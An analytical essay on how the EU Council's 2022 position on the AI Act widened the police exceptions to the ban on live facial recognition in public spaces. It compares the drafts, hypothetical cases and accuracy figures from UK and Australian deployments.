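# The EU Council's Widening of Police Exceptions for Real-Time Biometric Identification in the AI Act

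## Real-time biometric identification and the Commission's first draft

On 6 December 2022 the Council of the European Union, made up of ministers from the member states' governments, adopted its negotiating position on the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the EU's general law on AI. The Council kept the ban on live facial recognition by police in public places that the European Commission had proposed in April 2021, but added to the purposes for which police could still use it. In its press release, *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), the Council called the new wording a clarification, but opponents thought it went much further. According to heise online's news report on the vote, *AI Regulation*, Patrick Breyer, a Pirate Party member of the European Parliament, warned that it would justify permanent and widespread face surveillance, since there are always thousands of victims, threats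 and suspects to look for. The campaign network EDRi objected more fundamentally, in *Remote biometric identification* (2023), that such systems take away people's anonymity in public.

### How a live face match works

In live facial recognition, a camera films a place where people walk past. Software finds the faces in each frame and turns each one into a template, a set of numbers that represents its features. It then compares that template with those of everyone on a watchlist, the reference database of people the police are looking for. British police use the technique openly, and their official guidance, the College of Policing's *Live facial recognition* (2022), describes the aim as locating people on a predetermined watchlist.

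The software scores how similar two faces are, but it cannot establish that they belong to the same person. Somebody has to choose the threshold above which a score alerts an officer. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and the police set the threshold at 0.7. A woman walks past the camera and scores 0.73 against one photograph on the watchlist and below 0.5 against all the others. The score of 0.73 triggers an alert. With a threshold of 0.75, there would have been no alert, whether or not she was the woman in the photograph.

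An officer then compares the two images and decides whether to approach her. The College of Policing's *Terminology* defines a "true alert" as one where the image from the video and the image on the watchlist show the same person. In a "confirmed true alert", officers have also spoken to the person and established that they are the person on the watchlist. The UK's Immigration Enforcement tells staff in its *IE Facial Recognition Policy Document* to consider the person, the system and the surroundings when they assess an alert.

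The system can also fail to alert police when a wanted person passes the camera. The College of Policing attributes these misses to the software, the person, the surroundings and how high the threshold is set. Lowering the threshold catches more wanted people but also produces more false alerts about strangers. Even a system that made no mistakes would have to make a template of every face in view to find one wanted person, which is why the argument over the AI Act has been about passers-by at least as much as about suspects.

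### Identification, verification and delay

Identification compares one face with many to find out who somebody is, as when police scan a crowd. Verification, or authentication, is much easier because it compares one face with a single stored template, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Technology's Legal Edge's *Facial recognition the new EDPB 5/2022 guidelines are online* (2022) likens this to using one's face as a password. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 05/2022 on the use of facial recognition technology* (2023) recognise that police may use the technology for both, but the dispute over the AI Act concerned identification.

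An automated passport gate does the same job as the phone when it compares a traveller's face with the photograph in the passport. The case is less clear if the gate also checks the traveller against a list of wanted people, because that is a one-to-many search. In *Rules on biometrics in the AI proposal*, a set of slides for an expert group, the European Commission still placed border gates, along with identity checks at venue entrances, outside the AI Act and under the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data-protection law for police. It did so because the traveller knowingly steps up to a machine. *AI Act proposal* (Gross, 2021), a Commission presentation to the Council's working party, limited the ban to systems that work at a distance in an uncontrolled environment.

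"Remote biometric identification" is the legal term for finding out who someone is, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their face or another bodily trait with a database. The Commission's 2021 definition also required that the user of the system not know in advance whether the person would be present and could be identified.

The draft also distinguishes between identification in real time and identification after the fact. A real-time system captures an image, compares it and identifies the person at once or almost at once. In retrospective identification, which the legal texts call "post" identification, police run the same comparison later on recorded material. The Commission treated live use more severely because, it said, live use has an immediate effect on people and leaves little opportunity for further checks or corrections. This reasoning appears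 in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law, and is reproduced in *Facial Recognition* (2021), a compilation of the draft's provisions from the research site AI-Regulation.com.

If police filmed the crowd in a railway station, waited five minutes, and then ran the footage against a watchlist, this would seem to count as real-time use under the Commission's draft, even though the footage existed before the matching began. The draft's definition of real-time use included "limited short delays in order to avoid circumvention". After five minutes, the passengers are probably still in the station, and officers who get an alert have hardly more time to check it than with a live feed. Matching footage from last month would clearly be retrospective. The dividing line was a "significant delay", but the Commission did not specify its length, so a wait of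 several hours would have been hard to classify.

The ban was also limited to publicly accessible spaces, which the Commission defined as any physical place open to the public, whatever the conditions for entry. It did not matter who owned the place.

- A stadium counts. Spectators need a ticket, but anybody can buy one, and the European Commission listed stadiums by name in its slides.
- A train counts for the same reason. Public transport is on the same list.
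- An office normally does not count. People other than staff enter only if someone has invited or authorised them, and the Commission treated homes, private clubs, warehouses and factories in the same way.

Websites and other online spaces fell outside the definition. For places that were only partly public, such as a town hall with a public counter downstairs and offices above, the Commission wanted a case-by-case assessment.

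### How the EU makes a law

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law, and the Council and the European Parliament then have to agree on one text. The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) recounts how national officials worked through it in a Council working party while the chair passed from Portugal to Slovenia, France and the Czech Republic. On 18 November 2022 the member states' ambassadors unanimously sent the result to their ministers, who adopted it on 6 December as the Council's "general approach", the position governments agree among themselves before negotiating with the Parliament. The directly elected Parliament adopted its own position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence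 Act* records. Next come the trilogues, which Mondaq's *European Parliament adopts negotiating mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) describes as negotiations between the three institutions. The Parliament and the Council must each approve any resulting deal. The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state, although the police exceptions turned out to need national laws as well.

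### What the Commission proposed in 2021

The Commission placed the rule on police use among the prohibited practices in Article 5 of its draft. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) sets the wording beside the later versions from the Council and the Parliament. Article 5(1)(d) prohibited law-enforcement use of real-time remote biometric identification systems in publicly accessible spaces, except where and to the extent that it was "strictly necessary" to achieve any of three permitted objectives:

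- (i) a "targeted search" for specific potential victims of crime, missing children among them;
- (ii) preventing "a specific, substantial and imminent threat to the life or physical safety" of people, or preventing a terrorist attack;
- (iii) "detection, localisation, identification or prosecution" of someone who has committed, or is suspected of, an offence on the arrest-warrant list, if the member state concerned punishes that offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years.

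Gross gave the governments an example of each exception. In the first, police look for a kidnapped child. In the second, they have credible indications of a terrorist attack at a football match and switch on cameras at strategic places some hours beforehand. In the third, they have credible information that a wanted murderer is on the train from Madrid to Barcelona, and they run the system for a limited time at the station.

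The European Commission read the objectives more broadly than those easy cases suggest. In its expert-group slides, it took the search for victims to include missing people where the police cannot exclude a crime, and the prevention of threats to include cases unrelated to crime, such as a vulnerable missing person who urgently needs medication. The wording of point (ii) also leaves unclear whether a terrorist attack had to be imminent or whether only the other threats did.

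Point (iii) depended on a list that governments had drawn up two decades earlier for another purpose. A European arrest warrant is a request from a court or prosecutor in one member state that another member state arrest and hand over a person. Ordinarily the country receiving the request may first check that the act is a crime under its own law too. In the Council of the EU's *Council Framework Decision of 13 June 2002 on the European arrest warrant* (2002), the governments dropped that check for 32 categories of offence, again on condition that the maximum sentence in the requesting country is at least three years. Sorted by subject, the categories are:

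| Subject | Offence categories in Article 2(2) |
|---|---|
| Harm to people | murder and grievous bodily injury; rape; kidnapping, illegal restraint and hostage-taking; human trafficking; sexual exploitation of children and child pornography; trade in human organs and tissue; organised or armed robbery; crimes within the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court |
| Public security | terrorism; participation in a criminal organisation; sabotage; arson; seizure of aircraft or ships; trafficking in weapons, munitions and explosives; trafficking in nuclear or radioactive materials |
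| Money and deception | corruption; fraud; swindling; money laundering; counterfeiting currency; forging means of payment; forging administrative documents; counterfeiting and piracy of products; racketeering and extortion; computer-related crime |
| Illicit trade | drugs; hormonal substances and growth promoters; cultural goods; stolen vehicles |
| Other | environmental crime; facilitating unauthorised entry and residence; racism and xenophobia |

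The list is a strange standard for deciding when police may scan crowds, because governments compiled it to decide when they would hand over a suspect without first checking their own criminal code. Product piracy can qualify as well as murder. The three-year threshold excludes fewer cases than it may seem to, because it applies to the maximum sentence the law allows, not the sentence a particular offender is likely to get. If a country allows up to five years for swindling, a swindler who would probably be fined still meets the condition. The police also did not need an actual arrest warrant, as the European Commission said explicitly in its slides.

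The Commission at least partly recognised the problem, writing in a recital that live identification would be necessary and proportionate "to highly varying degrees" across the 32 categories. But it did not shorten the list. It left national legislatures and whoever authorised each use to distinguish among the categories.

That authorisation was the main safeguard. Under Article 5(3), the police had to submit a reasoned request and get approval before each use from a judicial authority or an independent administrative authority in the country concerned. The authority could approve the request only on "objective evidence or clear indications" that the use was necessary for a permitted objective and proportionate to it. This meant weighing the harm that might occur without the system against the consequences for everyone whose rights it affected. The use also had to be limited in time, place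 and the people it targeted. For the murderer on the Barcelona train, a request might have covered one station for one afternoon, with only that person's face on the watchlist. Article 14(5) also barred the police from acting on an alert until at least two people had verified and confirmed the identification.

In a "duly justified situation of urgency", police could start without approval and ask for it "only during or after the use". The Commission explained in a recital that this meant situations where police effectively and objectively could not get approval beforehand, and that they should then keep the use to the absolute minimum and apply as soon as possible. The article itself set no deadline for the late request and had no rule for what should happen if the authority rejected it.

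The exceptions had no direct effect, as Gross told the working party, so they did not by themselves permit any police force to use real-time biometric identification. Article 5(4) left each member state free to allow all, some or none of the permitted objectives, and a state that wanted to allow any had to pass an enabling national law. That law had to contain detailed rules on requesting, issuing, using and supervising authorisations, and to specify which objectives and which listed offences it covered. Without such a law, the ban on police use in that state would have been complete.

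The draft ban would still have been narrow. It covered only use, so companies could have kept developing and selling the systems. It covered only law enforcement, so it would not have applied to Brøndby IF, a Danish football club that has used live facial recognition outside its stadium since July 2019 to spot people it has barred from matches. Gross gave the club as an example of what the draft did not prohibit, although the place was publicly accessible and the matching was live. The ban also covered only real-time identification, so it would not have applied when Hamburg police analysed footage after the city's G20 summit to identify offenders.

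Both kinds of system would instead have counted as "high-risk", a category the Commission allowed subject to conditions. For these systems, the conditions included an outside assessment before sale and logs of each use. Existing data-protection law continued to apply. It was less clear whether a contractor or transport operator running live cameras for the police counted as law enforcement. The Commission defined law enforcement as the activities of law-enforcement authorities, which included other bodies only if national law had entrusted them with public powers. The Council later added activities carried out "on their behalf".

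## What the Council changed in December 2022

The Council kept the structure of Article 5. Live identification by police was still a prohibited practice with three permitted objectives, and police still needed an enabling national law and approval for each use. The Council changed the wording of the objectives and some of the definitions they rely on. Several of the changes are only a word or two long, and not all of them favour the police.

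### The permitted objectives

The Commission's proposal would have let police scan a crowd to prevent a "specific, substantial and imminent" threat to life or physical safety. The Council of the EU deleted "imminent" in its general approach, so a threat still had to be specific and substantial but could now be months away. The imminence requirement would have limited both when police could switch the cameras on and how long they could run them. Police who expect an attack on Saturday have a reason to scan that day and perhaps the day before, but if they have good information that somebody means to attack a hospital at some point this year, there is no obvious day to stop. Police would still have had to limit the use in time, but the authority approving it would have had less basis for judging that limit.

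The Council also added threats to health and to critical infrastructure. Adding health probably changed little, because it overlaps so much with life and physical safety. A threat to critical infrastructure, however, need not put anyone at risk. Article 3(45) defined critical infrastructure as an asset or system necessary for a service that is essential to "vital societal functions or economic activities", which covers the power grid and could cover much else.

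The Council put "the prevention of terrorist attacks" at the end of the sentence, apart from the adjectives. This made clear that an attack did not have to be imminent, a clarification police would have wanted.

The third objective changed most. The Commission had limited it to a "perpetrator or suspect" of an offence on the arrest-warrant list. The Council allowed police to locate or identify "a natural person" for the purposes of a criminal investigation, a prosecution or the execution of a criminal penalty, even if that person had done nothing wrong. Police could therefore run a live search for a witness who left a building just before a murder there, which the Commission's third objective did not allow. The new wording also covered convicted people who fail to report to prison, although "perpetrator" probably covered them already. The Council dropped the word "detection", which may have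 narrowed the objective slightly.

The Council then allowed police to use the system for "other specific offences" with a maximum sentence of at least five years, in addition to offences on the arrest-warrant list with a maximum of at least three. Under the Commission's draft, an offence missing from the list could never justify a search for a suspect, however severely a country punished it. Under the Council's text, national legislatures would still have had to choose the offences, but they could have chosen every one that met the threshold. Maximum sentences also differ between countries, so the same crime might have qualified in one country but not in another.

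The Council made only a small change to the first objective. The Commission had written "including missing children" after "specific potential victims of crime". The Council deleted those words from the article but kept them in recital 19. A missing child is usually a potential victim of crime, so police would have lost little or nothing.

Recital 19 otherwise does not match the Council's article well. It lists only threats to life or physical safety, terrorist attacks, and perpetrators or suspects of arrest-warrant offences that meet the three-year threshold. It omits health, critical infrastructure and the five-year rule. The drafters removed the word "three" from the recital's phrase "three exhaustively listed and narrowly defined situations" and added a long passage on identity checks, but they may have forgotten to update the rest. A court could have used the recital to read an ambiguous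 phrase in the article narrowly, but not to strike out a purpose that the article plainly allowed.

### Scanning on behalf of the police

The Commission's ban applied to use "for the purpose of law enforcement" and did not name the user. The Council specified use "by law enforcement authorities or on their behalf", and also added "on their behalf" to the definition of law enforcement in Article 3(41). The addition matters for organisations without public powers, such as a security contractor or a railway company.

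On one reading, the phrase lets these organisations use the exceptions made for the police. The Slovenian government, which chaired the Council's work in the second half of 2021, presented it this way in the cover note to its November 2021 draft, explaining that the systems "could also be used by other actors" working for law-enforcement authorities. The change worried opponents of face surveillance because, on this reading, a police force with few cameras of its own could use those in stations and shopping centres across the city.

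On the other reading, the phrase stops police from escaping the ban by outsourcing. Without it, they could have asked a contractor to run a search and then argued that the contractor was not a law-enforcement authority, so its work was not law enforcement as the Commission defined it. This reading explains why the words appear in the ban itself, before "unless", and why the Council also changed the general definition.

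The two readings are compatible because the exceptions apply to the same uses as the ban, so bringing contractors under one also brings them under the other. The phrase loosened the rules only if the Commission had banned contractors outright and kept the exceptions for the police. Article 5(4) partly supports this, since the Commission wrote there that national law should specify when "the competent authorities" may use the systems, but the Council left those words unchanged. On the legal text alone, the outsourcing reading seems modestly stronger, though an express mention of outside help might well have encouraged governments to arrange it.

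The Council did not say what "on their behalf" requires. A contract would surely be enough, but an informal request from an officer might not be. It is also unclear who is responsible for the system. The general approach defined the user as the person or body "under whose authority the system is used". If police direct the search and the railway company only supplies the cameras, the police are probably the user. If the company runs its own system and passes on the alerts, the company may be the user and have the user's legal duties.

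### Approval and human checks

The Council kept the strict necessity test, the weighing of harms against consequences, and the limits on time, place and people. It made the urgent procedure stricter. Police who started without approval now had to apply without undue delay while the system was still running, and to stop at once if the authority refused.

Suppose police start scanning a station for a kidnapper at two o'clock, apply for authorisation at half past two, and are refused at four. The Council's text would require them to stop scanning at four, whereas the Commission's draft would have let them scan all afternoon and apply the next morning. But the Council did not require them to delete the templates from those two hours or disregard an identification they had already made. The rule is also awkward for a search that finds its target within ten minutes, before anyone has had time to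 write the request.

National laws now had to include rules on reporting about authorisations as well as supervising them. But the Council loosened the Commission's wording on approval, from "each individual use" to "each use". This probably made little difference, since recital 21 still called for an "express and specific authorisation".

The Council of the EU made a more important change when it loosened the rule that two people must confirm an identification before police act on it. An October 2022 draft extended an exception from this rule to law-enforcement and immigration authorities. For a live alert, the second check is one of the few protections a misidentified passer-by has before an officer stops them. The same draft exempted high-risk systems used in policing and migration from registration in the EU's database.

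### The limits of the ban

The ban also depended on the definition of real-time remote identification, which the Council both widened and narrowed. The Commission's definition applied only if the user did not know beforehand whether the person would be present. Police who already knew that a wanted murderer was on a particular train could therefore have argued that scanning the platform was not remote biometric identification. The Council replaced that condition with a test of whether identification takes place without the person's "active involvement", which covers the murderer and everyone around him.

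The Council loosened the definition of real time by removing the Commission's mention of short delays from the article and requiring capture, comparison and identification to happen "instantaneously or near instantaneously". Police who waited five minutes before matching their station footage would therefore have had a better argument that the identification was not in real time. But the Council kept a warning against circumvention in recital 8, and a court that took it seriously would probably still have rejected that argument.

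Three further limits put whole situations outside the ban or the need for approval:

- **Identity checks.** Under recital 19, police and border, immigration and asylum authorities could use databases to identify someone in front of them who refuses to give a name or is unable to prove one, without prior authorisation. The Council's examples include an accident victim who cannot speak.
- **Border control areas.** Under recital 9, these are not publicly accessible spaces, and neither are prisons. Police who look for a suspect in an airport's departure hall are under the ban, but if they wait until the suspect joins the passport queue, they are not.
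- **National security.** The Commission had excluded systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. Article 2(3) now excluded military, defence and national-security activities from the whole Act, whoever carried them out.

The last exclusion could have mattered more than any change to the objectives. A live scan to prevent a terrorist attack can be police work or national security, depending on who orders it and why. Police work needed an enabling law and prior approval, but the AI Act required neither for a national security scan, even if a private company ran the cameras. Under recital -12a, a system built for national security comes under the Act once somebody uses it for law enforcement, but the Council did not say how to tell the two uses apart.

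### Four cases under both drafts

The following hypothetical cases are set in a country whose enabling law allows everything the EU text permits. In each, the police want to scan faces at a railway station, and the approving authority agrees that the scan is strictly necessary and proportionate.

| Case | Commission draft (2021) | General approach (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody plans to disable a power substation, with nobody in danger | Not as a threat; possible if it is terrorism or there is a suspect for a listed offence | Permitted as a threat to critical infrastructure |
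| A burglary suspect faces a maximum of five years | Not permitted | Permitted |
| A fraud suspect faces a maximum of three years | Permitted | Permitted |
| A railway company scans for the police | Unclear whether the ban applies | Ban applies, with the same exceptions as for police |

The substation example shows what the Council changed by adding critical infrastructure. The Commission's second objective would not apply if the plan posed no danger to life or physical safety, unless it amounted to terrorism. The third might apply, because sabotage and arson are both on the arrest-warrant list, but police would need a suspect and an offence that had already taken place. An attempt or a conspiracy could count if national law makes it an offence. Under the Council's general approach, a specific and substantial threat to critical infrastructure was enough. Whether the substation qualified would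 still have been open to argument, because it may not be "necessary" to an essential service if the grid can route power around it.

Burglary is the clearest example of the widening. The arrest-warrant list includes organised or armed robbery, but not an ordinary break-in by one unarmed person, so the Commission's draft ruled out a live search for a burglary suspect like this. The Council's general approach made such a search possible if the offence carried a maximum sentence of at least five years.

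The Commission's proposal already allowed police to scan thousands of commuters for a suspected fraudster, because fraud is on the arrest-warrant list. Critics' objections to such a search therefore apply to the Commission as well as the Council. The Council's change would also let police search for a witness to the fraud.

The Council's general approach was probably stricter for the railway company than the Commission's proposal. If the company's scan fell outside the Commission's ban, it needed no authorisation under the Act. The Council's version required a permitted objective and prior approval. Neither draft banned the company from scanning purely for its own purposes.

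### Who wanted the changes

Most of the wider wording on threats is older than the Czech presidency that completed the text. In October 2021 the Slovenian presidency asked governments for written comments on the first 29 articles, and 18 replied. The presidency's draft of 29 November already included critical infrastructure, health, use on behalf of police and the stricter urgent procedure, but still tied the third objective to the arrest-warrant list. The five-year rule and the phrase "a natural person" came the following year, under the French or Czech presidency.

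France presented the first complete draft, in which biometric recognition came first, in June 2022, according to Agence Europe's *French Presidency of EU Council clarifies possibilities of use for biometric recognition*. The Czech presidency produced further drafts between July and November, and the ambassadors sent the last one to the ministers unchanged.

It is harder to say which governments pressed for which changes, because the presidencies' cover notes do not attribute them. Interior and justice officials had some opportunity to influence the text. The working party that negotiated the Act dealt with telecommunications, but the Slovenian presidency held a separate workshop on 30 September 2021 on what the proposal would mean for justice and home affairs. The draft with the longer list of objectives came two months later. The timing is consistent with pressure from interior ministries,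 but it is weak evidence and does not identify a country.

There is better evidence about Ireland. In written comments of 4 October 2022, Irish officials complained that "real-time" might cover back-office processing already in place, and insisted that the Act must not interrupt it. They wanted to delete the condition that identity checks take place in the person's presence, and they called the two-person check a significant burden on existing systems. The Council kept the condition about presence, but fifteen days after Ireland's comments, the Czech draft extended the exception from the two-person check to police. Other governments may have asked for the same thing, so the change cannot be attributed to Ireland alone.

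These comments proposed no change to Article 5 itself, and they seem to have been written by officials who wanted to protect systems they already had. Ireland was also an unusual participant because, under recital 25, the police rules would not bind it where it had stayed out of the related EU cooperation on policing and criminal justice. Denmark had a similar exemption.

### "Clarifies" or "extends"

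In its cover note to ministers, the Council wrote that its text "clarifies the objectives" for which police may use live identification. A year earlier, the Slovenian presidency had described its own changes more candidly, writing that the list of objectives had been "slightly extended". The Council's final text went further than the Slovenian draft. The word "clarifies" fits the separate mention of terrorist attacks and perhaps the phrase "on their behalf", but not the five-year rule, which allowed searches for suspects whom the Commission's draft had excluded.

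Biometric Update's *EU countries agree to common position on biometrics in AI Act* reported that several civil society groups were unhappy with the outcome. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organisation, argued that the Council had weakened the prohibition. It pointed to the new grounds of critical infrastructure and health, the five-year rule and the exclusion of border control areas. It also criticised the exemptions for police and migration authorities from the requirements for high-risk systems.

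CDT was right that these changes gave the police more freedom, but it overstated one of them when it wrote that the Council authorised live identification for all offences with a sentence of at least five years. The five years referred to the maximum sentence, and the general approach did not itself authorise any use. A country could have excluded burglary or refused to allow live identification at all. CDT's criticism is strongest as a prediction of how governments would use the option.

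## The Parliament's full ban and the arguments on each side

In the position it adopted on 14 June 2023, the European Parliament deleted all three permitted objectives, which left a ban on real-time identification in publicly accessible spaces with no exceptions. It also removed the limitation to law enforcement, so the ban covered companies and everyone else. Brøndby IF would have had to switch off the face matching outside its stadium, and a railway company could not have used real-time identification either for the police or for itself.

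The Parliament was less strict about retrospective identification. According to Pingen's *EP’s Amendments to the AI Act* (2023), the Parliament banned this too, but let police use it to prosecute serious crimes with court authorisation. Under that exception, Hamburg police could still have searched their G20 footage for serious offences if a judge approved.

The exception for retrospective use was a concession to the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the Parliament's largest group. According to Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’*, the EPP got it after losing a committee vote on 11 May. The week before the final vote, the group surprised other members by tabling amendments to restore the Commission's exceptions for live use. Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position* reported that the Parliament rejected all of them. The 499 votes in favour on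 14 June were for the whole AI Act, so they are a poor measure of support for the ban.

### Two earlier calls for a ban

The EU's data-protection bodies had called for a full ban two years earlier, in June 2021, eight weeks after the Commission published its draft. EDPB-EDPS's *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021) proposed banning all automated recognition of people in publicly accessible spaces "in any context", whether by face, gait, voice or keystrokes. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data-protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. Their proposal went further than the Parliament later did because it also covered retrospective searches.

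In October 2021 the Parliament voted 377 to 248, with 62 abstentions, for a non-binding resolution on AI in policing, drafted by the Bulgarian social democrat Petar Vitanov. It called for a permanent ban on automated recognition in public spaces and for the authorities to monitor only people suspected of a crime, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls for permanent ban on facial recognition in public spaces* (2021). The vote came more than a year before the Council's general approach, so the Parliament's majority for a ban cannot have been a reaction to the Council's wider exceptions.

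### The case for a full ban

Supporters of a full ban argue that police have to scan everyone to find one person, and that people who expect to be scanned may stay away from protests and meetings. They also say that any exception equips police with cameras and software that can later be used for something else, and that a judge's approval cannot undo any of these effects. Governments have mostly replied implicitly, through the conditions they attached to the exceptions, though British police have made some of the same points more directly.

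The joint opinion objected that to identify a few individuals, police would process data about "an indiscriminate and disproportionate number" of people, such as passengers in stations and airports. Essex Police reply that their system deletes the data of anyone not on the watchlist in under a second. They compare it to an officer on a high street looking out for 1,000 people using their photographs.

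The comparison is fair for each passer-by, but no officer could check the 32,976 faces that the Essex system scanned in a single deployment. The Council did not really dispute that a scan without a match can be harmful, since its requirement to weigh the consequences for everyone affected would otherwise make little sense. The dispute is over how much such a brief intrusion should count against finding a murderer.

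The data-protection bodies argued that losing anonymity in public directly harms freedom of expression, assembly and movement, but they did not estimate how many people would stay at home for fear of being recognised. The governments answer that an authority can refuse to approve a scan at a demonstration, or limit it to one street for one hour. That reassures only demonstrators who know about the decision. Somebody who sees a camera on a lamp post usually cannot tell whether it is matching faces, and the joint opinion noted that nobody had solved the problem of how to inform people.

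The Parliament's position has a similar weakness. As the EDPB-EDPS opinion pointed out, identifying protesters afterwards from footage is also likely to deter people from protesting. The Parliament would limit this to serious crimes, though, which should reassure most of them.

Karen Yeung, a law professor quoted in the University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a 'Wild West'*, stresses that police can easily scale up the technology and that there is much room for misuse. The legal counterargument is that any use outside the permitted objectives would still be illegal, however many cameras the police own.

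Police use of live facial recognition can grow quickly, as it has in Britain. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using it, according to POST, the UK Parliament's research service. The British government plans to increase the number of camera vans fivefold to 50, according to Wilding and Booth in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (2026), the London Assembly member Zoë Garbett argues that London police mainly use it to arrest people for theft and do not use it to find missing people.

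But Britain expanded police use of facial recognition without a dedicated law, while the Council required an enabling national law and approval for each use. The argument also counts partly against the Parliament's ban, since police who are allowed to search recorded footage will keep their cameras and much of the same software.

Amnesty International (2023) holds that no fix, "technical or otherwise", can make remote biometric identification compatible with human rights. The joint opinion gave a more practical reason to distrust judicial authorisation, which is that there will almost always be enough suspects to justify using the system continuously. Governments can answer that judges already approve house searches and phone taps, which are more intrusive for the people concerned.

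However, a warrant to search a house mostly affects the people who live there. A judge who approves a scan of a station can limit it to one afternoon and one wanted person, but it will still scan the other passengers' faces. Neither the Commission nor the Council capped the total number of scans. If a judge considers each request separately, each may look proportionate even though together they cover the city's main stations every day. I think this is the most serious problem with relying on authorisation, and a cap or a public count of approvals would only partly solve it.

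### The case for exceptions

The governments' case starts with emergencies. In the debate on 13 June 2023, the French EPP member Geoffroy Didier accused the other groups of putting "positions of principle" ahead of "emergency situations", Agence Europe reported. His Dutch colleague Jeroen Lenaers called the Commission's exceptions targeted and balanced.

Under the Parliament's text, police looking for a kidnapped child could, with a court's approval, have searched yesterday's station footage to learn where the child had been, but they could not have set the cameras to raise an alert when the child crossed the platform today. Public appeals and door-to-door enquiries may take too long to save the child. Scanning two stations for one evening, with only the child and the kidnapper on the watchlist, would intrude little on each passenger and might save the child's life. Supporters of a full ban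 have to accept that it would rule out such a scan. The argument for scanning is much weaker when police are looking for a burglar, whom they could probably still arrest next month.

Vitanov replied in the debate that "those who want to hide will succeed and innocent people will pay the price". He was partly right about hiding, since a kidnapper can wear a mask or look at the ground, but the child is not trying to hide. Whether innocent people are harmed depends a good deal on how often the system is wrong.

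### How many alerts are right

Suppose that police scan 50,000 people, slightly fewer than the 56,000 faces that Cambridgeshire Police scanned in Peterborough, as Elworthy reported in *Police scan 56,000 faces using facial recognition in Peterborough* (2026). Two of the 50,000 are wanted, and the system detects 90% of wanted people. On average it will produce 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 correct alerts. The number of false alerts depends on the other 49,998 people:

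| False-alert rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8 | about 50 | 1.8 ÷ 51.8 = about 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.8 | about 5 | 1.8 ÷ 6.8 = about 26% |

A system that wrongly flags only one stranger in 1,000 can still be wrong in 97% of its alerts, because strangers far outnumber wanted people. If 20 of the 50,000 were wanted instead of two, the share of correct alerts at the higher error rate would rise from 3% to about 26% with the same software.

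British police guidance suggests a ceiling of 1 in 1,000 for most operations, according to National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), so assuming that rate is not extreme. London's first trials did about as badly as the arithmetic implies. University of Essex researchers found that about four in five matches were wrong, according to Police Professional's *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*.

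### What recent tests and deployments found

Recent systems do much better. Most published figures come from Britain and Australia. Germany has used live recognition against serious crime, but Gikay (2025) notes that accuracy and the legal limits still need adequate testing as countries implement the AI Act.

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the software that Essex Police use. It ran the software on video from 2022 in which 401 volunteers and paid extras walked through crowds at real police deployments in London. The software detected 89% of them when they were on the watchlist. The laboratory estimated a false-alert rate of 1 in 5,700 with 18,000 images on the watchlist and 1 in 57,000 with 1,800. These estimates are rough because the laboratory scaled them down from a watchlist of 180,000 images, against which only three participants had triggered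 false alerts.

A University of Cambridge study tested the same software at the same threshold in live use. According to Wilding and Booth, 188 actors walked past police vans in Chelmsford. The system detected only 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports. The cameras, the light and the way people walked may all have contributed to the lower detection rate. False alerts were very rare, but four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, compared with a quarter of the sample. Essex Police paused their deployments after the study and resumed them in April 2026.

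Police deployments involve far more people, but they cannot measure detection, because nobody knows how many wanted people walked past unnoticed. They do give a count of false alerts:

| Police force | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, five months in 2026 | 1,380,882 | 9 of 292 alerts | 122 |
| London, September 2024 to September 2025 | more than 3 million | about 1 in 300,000 faces | 962 |
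| Essex, 16 deployments listed by June 2026 | about 281,000 | 0 of 145 alerts | 44 |

The Australian figures come from Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Western Australia Facial Recognition Trial Reports 122 Arrests, Alert Links Unspecified* (2026). For London, the arrest data come from the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) and the false-alert rate from the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Essex row is the sum of the results Essex Police publish for each deployment.

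Police in Western Australia reported an error rate of 0.00065%, which is nine false alerts divided by all the faces scanned. Civil Liberties Australia disputes the calculation. Dividing the false alerts by all alerts gives an error rate of about 3%, which is more useful to someone an officer has just stopped. Even so, about 97% of the alerts were correct, compared with 3% or 26% in the worked example.

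Better software explains only part of the difference. In Essex, the system raised a correct alert for about one face in 1,900, while in the example only one person in 25,000 was wanted. The Essex watchlists usually held more than 2,000 people, and for less serious offences the force generally lists only people connected with the town. A search for one kidnapper would produce far fewer correct alerts. It should also produce far fewer false ones if false alerts fall roughly in proportion to the size of the watchlist, as the laboratory assumed when it scaled its results down. Inaccuracy is therefore a weak objection to the narrow searches governments use as examples, but a better one to scanning crowds against very long lists.

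### Arrests that police might have made anyway

A correct alert does not always lead to an arrest. In Western Australia, alerts led officers to speak to 146 registered sex offenders. Big Brother Watch (2025), a British civil-liberties group, objected that most of the people flagged in London were not wanted for arrest.

It is much harder to say how many of the arrests depended on the technology. Courts already wanted 549 of the 962 people arrested in London, according to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*. Police knew who these people were and might have found some of them at home or when stopping them for something else. Others may have avoided the police for years. The total does not separate the two groups. Police in Western Australia did not specify how their 122 arrests were linked to the alerts, according to EconoTimes.

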